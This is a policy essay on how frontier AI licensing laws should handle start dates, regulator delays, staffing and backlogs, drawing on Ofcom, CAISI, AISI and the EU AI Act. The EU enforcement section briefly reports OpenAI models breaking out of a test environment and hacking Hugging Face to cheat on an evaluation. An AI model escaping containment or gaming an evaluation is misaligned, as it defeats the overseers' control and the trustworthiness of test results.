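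The July dates may change. On 19 November Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic cosponsor, released a new summary under which state laws more protective than the federal rules would survive. The full text had not been released by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Both H.R. 9925 and S. 2938 will lapse unless they become law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a successor bill will probably need Republican support too.

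### When the regulator doesn't answer

Even a well-chosen start date does not help a company whose application goes unanswered. The federal Administrative Procedure Act offers some protection, because it requires agencies to complete licensing proceedings within a reasonable time and lets courts order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. But such a lawsuit can outlast the few months in which a frontier model earns most of its money. A licensing statute therefore needs a deadline in days for deciding applications, and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it.

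Some laws treat silence as approval. Companies planning a large US merger must notify the government, and can usually complete the deal if 30 days pass without a request for more information. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can generally begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects. Approval by default works when officials have enough staff to catch the bad cases in time. It would be dangerous during the first year of frontier AI licensing, because a backlog would mean that models were approved without anyone examining them. Developers could make that more likely by all applying in the same week, or by hiding a worrying test result in thousands of pages.

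If the regulator's silence counts as refusal, the public is safer and the developer at least has a decision to appeal. But officials can then reject an application without giving reasons, which leaves a court with no reasoning to review. A statute can discourage this by making the regulator justify the refusal in court and carry the burden of proof.

The law can also extend the deadline when the agency misses it. This is the mildest default, but without a cap on extensions it amounts to having no deadline. It suits renewals, where the Administrative Procedure Act already keeps an existing licence in force while the agency considers an application filed on time.

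A regulator can also avoid a deadline by declaring an application incomplete, if the time limit runs only from a complete application. The statute should give the regulator a short period, perhaps ten working days, to list everything that is missing, and bar it from adding to the list later unless the developer changes the model.

What happens when the regulator misses its deadline can depend on the type of application. For a new frontier model, it seems right to allow one short extension and then treat the application as refused, with an immediate right of appeal, because a wrong approval might do a lot of harm. Automatic approval is reasonable for a minor change to a licensed model, if the regulator has defined in advance what counts as minor.

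The FRONTIER Act has no default for assessor licences, but it has a careful one for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model with a provisional order that lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. Those periods total 40 days, five short of the limit. The Secretary can issue a longer, final order only while the provisional one is in force and, if the developer asked for a hearing, only after deciding it. If the Secretary misses the deadline and day 45 passes, the suspension ends, and the Secretary can issue a new provisional order only on materially different facts.

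A delay therefore frees the developer from the order. That default makes sense for an order that interrupts a lawful business on preliminary evidence, but it would make less sense for a first application to release a model that no official has tested.

Congress has just passed a permitting law for construction and energy projects that sets strict deadlines for agency reviews, with final passage in the House on 1 December 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The law also lets applicants sue if they believe a discriminatory government policy is delaying them. A similar right would help an AI company that officials had singled out, but would do little for one delayed by a general backlog.

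### Constitutional limits on waiting

A licence duty with no time limit may also be unconstitutional. Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the leading case on delay, Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law did not guarantee a prompt court decision. It held that censors may hold back a film only for a brief, specified period before a judge rules, and that the censors must go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof. The Court let Freedman challenge the law even though he had never applied for permission.

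The Court applied part of this reasoning to business licences in *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990). Dallas required licences for sexually oriented businesses, some of which sold books and films. The police had 30 days to approve an application, but the inspections that had to come first had no deadline, so the city could postpone a licence indefinitely. The Court held the scheme invalid for businesses engaged in protected expression. An AI law could make the same mistake if it gave the regulator 60 days to decide, counted from an assessor's report that had no deadline.

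It is less clear how far these cases apply to frontier models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads in that way. A licence that depends on the security of a data centre seems to have little to do with speech, but one that depends on what a model may tell its users looks much more like film censorship. Even where a permit affects speech, the Supreme Court requires fewer safeguards if officials ignore the content of that speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld permits for large events in parks without requiring the full *Freedman* safeguards, though the city still had to have clear standards and let applicants challenge its decisions in court. A frontier licence that depended only on measured dangers,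 such as help with building weapons, would have a better chance of being upheld than one that let officials judge a model's opinions.

Courts sometimes repair a statute by supplying missing time limits. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned pictures seized by customs officers, the Supreme Court read in a limit of 14 days to begin court proceedings and 60 days to finish them in the trial court. Those limits could be a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which would keep most challenges to a provisional order out of court until a final order replaces it. A developer could wait 45 days without seeing a judge, although the bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. If a court regarded releasing a model as speech, it might find that wait too long.

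The guarantee of due process applies whether or not AI models count as speech. The government may not take away a person's liberty or property without fair procedures, and timing is part of fairness. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer's licence after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not assure a prompt hearing afterwards. Bullock made a related complaint that the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in June 2026 gave the company no due process.

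These protections are strongest for companies already in business. A first-time applicant usually has no property right in a licence that officials may refuse at their discretion, but a developer with paying customers loses something it already has when a new duty makes its service illegal. If the government tried to fine that developer for lacking a licence that no official could yet issue, the developer would have a strong due-process defence. It might also sue before being fined. Under *Freedman*, a company that persuaded a court to treat its model as speech could challenge the whole licensing scheme on the first day without applying for a licence, and an injunction could suspend the duty during appeals.

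## Building the regulator before the duty begins

A good commencement clause limits the harm a late regulator can do, but having the regulator ready is better still. A government can do much of the work of preparing it before the licensing law passes. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, had 346 people working on its new online safety role about seven months before the Online Safety Act became law, according to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023).

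### The steps and their order

| Step | What must come first | What officials can do before enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Enactment | Draft the rules from the bill's text |
| A head | A post that exists in law | Choose an acting head |
| Start-up money | A grant or loan | Use an existing body's budget, where its purposes allow |
| Technical staff | Money | Hire testers into an existing institute |
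| Secure computing | Money and a few engineers | Build it for voluntary testing |
| Standards | Technical staff | Publish drafts and collect comments |
| Application form | Draft standards | Try it on volunteers |
| Independent assessors | Final standards | Train them on the drafts |
| Appeals | Enactment and separate funding | Write the procedure |
| Trial run | Staff, draft standards and a form | Test one company's model from start to finish |

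Almost nothing can start until the regulator has money and staff. Once it has a core team, different people can work on computing, standards and appeals at the same time. The longest sequence of dependent steps is securing money, hiring staff, writing standards and accrediting assessors, so finishing the application form or the computer systems early does not bring the opening day forward.

A regulator without a head can be unable to use powers the law has already given it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later without a director. It could not use its powers to supervise lenders other than banks until President Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012. A licensing statute can prevent this by letting an acting head use all the regulator's powers from the first day.

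Ofcom paid for its preparation out of receipts from radio spectrum licences, which it would otherwise have handed to the Treasury, and planned to recover the cost from industry fees later. A US regulator could similarly start on a loan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, already draws on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A federal agency can do only so much before enactment, because it may spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, so CAISI could buy test equipment early but could not set up a licensing office.

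Hiring is probably the hardest step to speed up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the government needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wants them to come for "tours of duty". A Senate bill covered in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* would widen the government's authority to hire AI experts. Britain has managed to recruit from AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute staffed by former OpenAI and Google employees.

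People with that background can also attract suspicion. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Rules on shareholdings and returning to industry should be ready before the first recruits arrive, since these rules affect who applies.

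The regulator can test models on the developer's servers, or on its own secure computers using copies of the weights. Testing on the developer's servers is quick and keeps the weights in one place, but the developer may see the tests and train its next model to pass them. Holding copies requires security at least as good as the developer's, which could take longer to build than the rest of the office. For the first year, testing on the developer's servers with some tests held back seems good enough.

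Drafters of standards have to turn broad aims into tests. ControlAI, for instance, would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems. An official applying that rule would have to decide whether it covers a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a training program. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are also awkward to test. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)).

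In the trial run, officials should give the testers a model with a known dangerous flaw, without telling them what the flaw is. If the testers miss it, the regulator will find out before anyone relies on its approval. Officials should also send one mock refusal through the appeal body, to test whether the written reasons make sense to somebody who took no part in the decision. The first company to be refused a licence will probably challenge the decision within days.

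### What Ofcom had ready and what was late

The British government announced its plans to tackle online harms in April 2019 and confirmed Ofcom as the regulator in December 2020. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, so Ofcom had almost three years to prepare. In July 2020 it had estimated that it would need nearly 350 extra staff, and by March 2023 it had almost exactly that number. It had also spent about £56 million, finished 24 research projects and set up a unit to supervise what it expected to be the 20 largest and riskiest services.

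The bill kept changing while Ofcom prepared. Ministers added fraudulent advertising and pornography sites in March 2022. That November they removed the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, and in June 2023 they announced more powers for Ofcom. Ofcom raised its staffing estimate to more than 450. The expected date for the law slipped from February to October 2023, and the first fee income slipped by a year, to 2025–26. In 2023 Ofcom forecast a total cost of £169 million by March 2025. *Internet*, a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, Narayan (2026), reports that Ofcom had received about £281.3 million for online safety by February 2026.

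Ofcom also had to produce more than 40 regulatory documents, and it could not enforce companies' duties until it had published the relevant ones. At a hearing soon after the Act became law, the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, called this work "an object lesson" in how a regulator prepares for a major new law. IET's *Online Safety Bill could take years to implement by Ofcom, MPs warn* reported the committee's later warning that the public might wait years for the benefits.

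The early start saved time at first. Ofcom published draft codes on illegal content two weeks after the Act became law, but then needed more than a year to consult on and finish them. The first duties became enforceable only on 17 March 2025, nearly 17 months after enactment. Ofcom put off its register of the platforms with extra duties until July 2026, partly because of a court challenge. Even so, it was much further along than the EU governments that had not named their AI Act authorities by the deadline.

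A frontier AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies than Ofcom, which expected to cover more than 100,000 services, most of them overseas. A licence limited to frontier developers might cover ten. But each case would be far more technical, and Ofcom was already an established regulator that supervised video platforms. Ofcom also didn't have to approve services before they could operate. Under a licence duty with a fixed start date, a similar delay would have closed companies down.

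Ofcom's experience suggests spending first on what the regulator will need even if the bill is amended. Testers and computers will be useful under almost any version of a licensing law, but a detailed application form might be obsolete after the committee stage. The cost also looks modest for this industry, since the whole £169 million divided among ten developers would be about £17 million each. But a regulator funded by ten equal fees would lose a tenth of its income if one company left, so the law should let it keep a reserve.

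### How long American rules take

US agencies face a similar wait for detailed standards. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and then publishes a final rule. A White House office reviews significant rules before each publication and can usually take up to 90 days each time. Comment periods often last 60 days, and a major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. If each period runs its full length, the total is

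90 + 60 + 90 + 60 = 300 days

and that leaves no time to draft the rule or read the comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license independent assessors, allows 180 days for its licensing rules. The Commerce Department could meet that deadline only by hurrying every stage or by using a faster procedure.

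The usual shortcut is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect on publication. The agency takes comments afterwards and can then revise the rule. This removes the first White House review, the first comment period and often the delay before the rule takes effect, so a prepared agency could have binding standards within a few months of enactment. GAO found that agencies skipped the proposal stage for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010, sometimes because Congress had told them to.

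Unless the statute tells an agency to issue rules without first taking public comments, the agency must show good cause for skipping them, and courts read that exception narrowly. A tight statutory deadline is usually not enough on its own. If a court struck down the standards while the licence duty stayed in force, companies would need a licence that nobody could properly issue. Congress can avoid this by ordering an interim final rule in the statute. It should also make that rule expire, perhaps after 18 months, so that the agency has to consult the public and write a lasting version.

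In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim final regulations for the security of chemical plants, and the department published them almost on time, in April 2007. Plants then had to submit security plans for approval, but the department had far too little capacity to review them. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans in its queue.

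### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test frontier models, and these are the obvious places to start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. It had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for it in October.

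AISI has no power to make a developer do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to a model before release. On 1 December 2026 the prime minister was still asking companies to work with it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

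The American body is much smaller. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months. The Associated Press gives the center's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes part of the loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

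The US centre may soon get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. H.R. 9363, a House bill to write the centre into law, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers even the current $15 million too little for the centre's existing tasks, which don't include licensing.

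The centre's technical staff are widely thought to be among the best in Washington, but neither the government nor the companies have to act on their findings. When the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the centre had apparently tested the technology days before, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. That month the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), from Senator Ted Budd, raised reports of that order with two senior White House officials. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials have more recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A licensing regulator in the same position would find it hard to persuade anyone that it had decided an application on the evidence.

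### A new agency or an existing body

ControlAI, the campaign group that proposes three kinds of licence, would turn both institutes into licensing regulators. In Britain, AISI would become an independent regulator under its parent department. A board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds for licences and could order a company to shut down a model. In the United States, the institute would leave the Commerce Department and be run by a commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate the commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one.

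Neither version includes a timetable, a headcount or a budget, and the two starting points are very different. AISI's annual budget is larger than the total Ofcom had spent on online safety by March 2023, about seven months before the Online Safety Act passed. With lawyers, case officers and an appeal body, AISI could plausibly become a regulator. The American centre would supply a good core team, but the government would have to build nearly everything else.

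A commission might also be slow to start, because it can't act until enough members are in office. For much of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, the Federal Election Commission had too few members to make most decisions. Balanced membership protects applicants from one party's control, but someone must be able to decide cases while the Senate considers the first nominees. ControlAI accepts that it may be reasonable to leave the institute in Commerce or move it to another department, such as Energy or Homeland Security. It rules out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for the institute to work with US companies.

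Giving the job to an existing body saves time on payroll, buildings, procurement and legal advice, but the new regulator inherits that body's priorities. The US Commerce Department, for example, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with refusing a licence to a major company. Some members of Congress have considered the Energy Department, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Existing sector regulators seem a worse choice, at least in Britain. Many there lack the money, powers and AI expertise even for their present work, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

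The British committee disagrees with ControlAI about AISI's role. It wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and block releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules.

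ControlAI points out that the government has already promised AISI a statutory basis, but a body can exist in statute without having any power over companies. The version of the promise described in the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

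There are good reasons to keep licensing decisions out of AISI. The institute assesses companies' safeguards and suggests improvements, so as a regulator it would be judging fixes it had recommended. Companies might also tell it less if their answers could lose them a licence. A legal power to demand information would only partly make up for this, because a regulator can't easily demand documents it doesn't know exist.

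A wholly separate regulator, however, would compete with AISI for the same few experts and would open later. The quickest sensible arrangement is probably to put a small licensing office in an existing department and have AISI run its tests under a written agreement. The office would make the decisions and publish its reasons. The legislature could give the office full independence later, once it has a staff and some decided cases. In the United States, the statute would also have to protect, from the start, the testers' right to publish.

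### How many assessors the first year needs

The chemical security programme shows how badly a regulator can underestimate its queue. The arithmetic is simple enough to do before the bill passes. In the following example all the figures are invented. The regulator has 30 assessors, each with 1,600 working hours a year, and a review takes 1,500 hours:

30 × 1,600 ÷ 1,500 = 32 cases a year

On opening day there are 20 existing cases, and companies submit 24 new ones each year. With 30 assessors, the regulator can decide 32 cases a year, so it reduces the backlog by only 8 a year and needs 2.5 years to clear it. With 60 assessors, it can decide 64 cases a year, so it reduces the backlog by 40 a year and clears it in six months. Doubling the staff clears the backlog five times as fast because keeping up with new cases takes 22 or 23 assessors, and only the rest reduce the backlog.

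| Assessors | Time to clear the backlog at 1,500 hours a review | At 2,000 hours a review |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 37.5 years | Never; the backlog grows |
| 30 | 2.5 years | Never; it stays at 20 |
| 42 | Just under a year | About two years |
| 60 | Six months | Ten months |

The second column of times matters because nobody knows how long a licensing review will take. METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a rough idea. Four people working 40 hours a week for 11 weeks put in 1,760 hours. That was a broad investigation of a company, not a licence review, but it suggests that 1,500 hours is not an absurd guess. The regulator should do a trial run to get a better figure before deciding how many people to hire.

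Opening the regulator early has a limited effect on the backlog if new models keep arriving. Suppose the 30 assessors start six months before the duty begins, and companies are already submitting new cases at the normal rate. The assessors would cut the backlog by only four cases in that time and would need two more years to clear the other 16.

Extra staff for the first year would do more. The regulator needs 42 assessors to clear the queue within a year, but after that, about 25 would be slightly more than enough for new cases. It could borrow the rest from universities, AI institutes or accredited private firms on one-year contracts. If an assessor costs $300,000 a year including overheads, again an invented figure, 42 would cost $12.6 million. That is more than the American centre's annual appropriation and well over half of what H.R. 9363 would give it.

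If the 30 assessors take cases strictly in turn, a new model submitted on opening day waits seven and a half months before anyone looks at it, probably longer than the period in which it would earn most of its money. Taking new models first would avoid most of that wait, since the regulator has enough capacity for the 24 new cases a year. Existing models would then wait up to two and a half years for a decision, which is tolerable only if the law lets them keep running under some supervision until then.

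## How the EU AI Act's deadlines ran ahead of its authorities

The European Union's AI Act set dates for new duties before most of the bodies needed to apply them existed. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and spread its duties over the following three years. National authorities supervise most of the AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, which are those with sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, through its AI Office.

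The Act does not require frontier developers to have a licence. A company can release a model in Europe without prior approval, although the Commission can restrict or recall it afterwards. The closest thing to a licence is the certificate that some high-risk systems need from an outside assessor before they go on sale, and the timetable for these certificates went badly wrong.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
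|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | 2025 | Missed |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | On time, with no fines for a year |
| Governments name national authorities | 2 August 2025 | 16 of 27 still not finished in November 2026 |
| Guidance on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Missed; drafts followed later |
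| Commission can enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

### Twenty-seven governments and one deadline

Every member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale and can fine companies. A notifying authority approves the private assessors that examine high-risk systems before sale, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Governments must also give these authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure under the Act's article *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact* (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu).

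Most governments missed the deadline. A month later, the Commission's list included only seven of the 27 member states, and France, Germany and Italy were not among them, as ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported. The list had grown to just eight when Marcelin checked it in March 2026. Even that number overstates progress, because the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries, including Spain's, as awaiting final adoption.

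Progress was faster later in 2026. By early November, six governments (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had still named no authority and ten had made only a provisional choice, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report of figures the Commission had confirmed. The other 11 had finished, 15 months after the deadline.

Ireland was one of the quickest countries to appoint its authorities, and it did so without creating a new agency. Four days before the deadline, it designated existing bodies in law, including its central bank and data protection commission, and made a minister the national contact point until parliament could set up an AI office (Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*). Other governments could have used the same temporary arrangement.

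Governments seem to have faced few consequences for being late. The Commission can start legal proceedings against a member state that names no authority, but in November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to do so. In September 2025, 31 digital rights organisations had complained that the Commission's lack of response was making governments hesitate, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. They pointed to Hungary, which had passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts say the Act forbids. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but Hungary is one of the six countries that have not named anyone to enforce them.

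The Commission had an easier job than the member states because it could set up the AI Office inside its own departments. It did so in early 2024, months before the Act came into force. So a licensing law should probably name one regulator in its text and avoid any step that needs many governments to act separately.

### A year of duties without fines

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though developers got two more years to comply for models already on the market. Developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

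The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It describes the year between the duties taking effect and that date as a deliberate feature of the Act, and says its AI Office used the time to collect information and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Most developers of the most advanced models signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Act had called for the code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

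This enforcement grace period seems to have worked well for companies that wanted to cooperate, but much less well for the others. When the AI Office could make formal demands, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had been under a legal duty for a year but had neither published a proper training-data summary nor taken part in the dialogues (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

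The missing powers might also have mattered in an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission could not yet compel OpenAI to hand over documents. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that a European association of small technology companies complained of "silence" from Europe. The powers arrived within days, so the Commission lost little. Had this happened in September 2025, the Commission would have had to wait 11 months for them.

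A grace period like the EU's year without fines suits duties that a company can carry out alone. A developer can document its model and test it for dangers even if the regulator has no staff, but it cannot issue itself a licence. A licensing law that copied the grace period would therefore also need to give existing developers a lawful way to operate until the regulator can issue licences.

### Why the high-risk duties had to wait

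The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't define what is appropriate for a tool that ranks job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their national members comment and vote. The Commission then checks each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, the law presumes that a company following the standard has met the matching requirement.

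The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the text of the Act. The standards bodies then missed their 2025 deadline, which eTrade for all treats as an institutional failure rather than a change of policy. The subject was surely part of the difficulty, because national delegations had to agree on how to test for problems such as bias while researchers were still arguing about the methods.

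The Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards were late. But the Commission had no deadline for these, and they were late too, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which later postponed the duties. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines with a list of examples to help companies tell whether their systems were high-risk (Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting*, 2026). The guidelines were still drafts when the postponement became law that July (Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*).

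Most companies could technically have complied anyway. The standards are voluntary, and a company can work from the text of the Act, though an authority may later disagree with its interpretation. Makers of hiring and credit-scoring tools can also assess their own systems without an outside assessor.

The problem was much worse for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A company may assess its own biometric system only if it applies the official standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise, it needs a certificate from a notified body, the Act's name for an assessor that a national authority has approved. The late standards therefore left more companies needing an assessor, while delays in setting up the authorities slowed the approval of assessors. A company can use an assessor from any member state, so a few quick governments could have approved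 enough for the whole EU. But if no country had approved one in time, these companies would have been unable to meet their legal duty.

AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, raised a similar difficulty. HealthAI, which consulted 20 people and organisations about the Act, reports that governments had approved 51 assessors under the EU's medical device law by October 2025. It says those assessors need further expertise in AI and data science before they can qualify under the AI Act, and it calls assessor capacity a critical bottleneck.

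The 2026 amendments offer some relief by letting assessors already approved under certain product laws assess AI systems, on conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without separate approval under the AI Act. These assessors may also be able to apply for approval under both laws at once. But the 18 months end in late January 2028, and the duties for AI in products don't begin until August 2028. An assessor still without AI Act approval in January would have to stop assessing AI systems about six months before the duties begin, probably just as demand was rising.

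### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk duties. Under a readiness clause in the original version, the duties for sensitive uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and those for products 12 months after. The latest possible start dates would have been 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

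The final law dropped the readiness test and turned the backstops into fixed dates, which ruled out an earlier start. Under the original version, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that everything was ready, the duties for sensitive uses would have started on 1 July, five months before the fixed date. If the standards were late again, the duties would start on the same day under both versions.

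The postponement almost came too late. The old date was already law, so companies had to prepare for August 2026 until the amendment passed. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reported that the Commission was considering a separate fast-track bill in case the amendment didn't pass. Negotiations broke down in the spring of 2026, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The dispute was about how the Act should treat products that already have their own safety laws, and had little to do with the dates. Negotiators had a draft agreement by 8 May, the date on the text in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final version, a regulation that binds directly in every member state, took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

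It would be risky for a frontier licence to depend on such a last-minute rescue. If a licence had been due in August 2026 and no regulator had been able to issue it, a dispute over product law would have brought developers within a week of having to switch off their models. It is much safer to write the fallback into the original statute, when legislators still need each other's votes to pass it.

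The European Union's reason for postponing the duties is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which put the effective start of the duties at risk and threatened to raise costs significantly. Companies would have had to design their systems around their own reading of the Act, and perhaps redesign them when the standards appeared.

eTrade for all reports that critics described the delay as closer to a retreat. Digital rights groups had warned before the proposal that each delay would weaken people's protection and the EU's credibility. The postponement also rewarded governments and standards bodies that had missed their own deadlines by giving them more time, while companies that had already paid for compliance got nothing for it. People such as job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection against faulty screening tools.

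Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different duties. It made sense to postpone any duty that depended on a certificate nobody could issue. It is harder to see why a maker of hiring software needed until December 2027 to start keeping proper records or to let a person overrule the software. The EU could have started those duties on time and given companies a grace period for honest mistakes about what the Act required.

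The new dates could fail in the same way. The Omnibus urges the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the duties begin on the fixed dates whether or not they are ready. The Commission's guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to pass another postponement or let the duties begin without the standards.

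### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan reported that the responsible unit had 36 people just before these powers took effect. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* suggests the unit has since grown. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

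It opened several channels for complaints at the start. Staff of AI companies can report violations anonymously, and businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about that company. The general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on models, so the public can't use it to report an unsafe frontier model (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

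The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's account gives the 29th. Besides the letters about training data, the office sent one set of requests about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. CSIS notes that the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluations. A regulator that can request information can therefore learn about safety practices it can't directly impose.

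A request is normally the mildest step. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. On 11 September, asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

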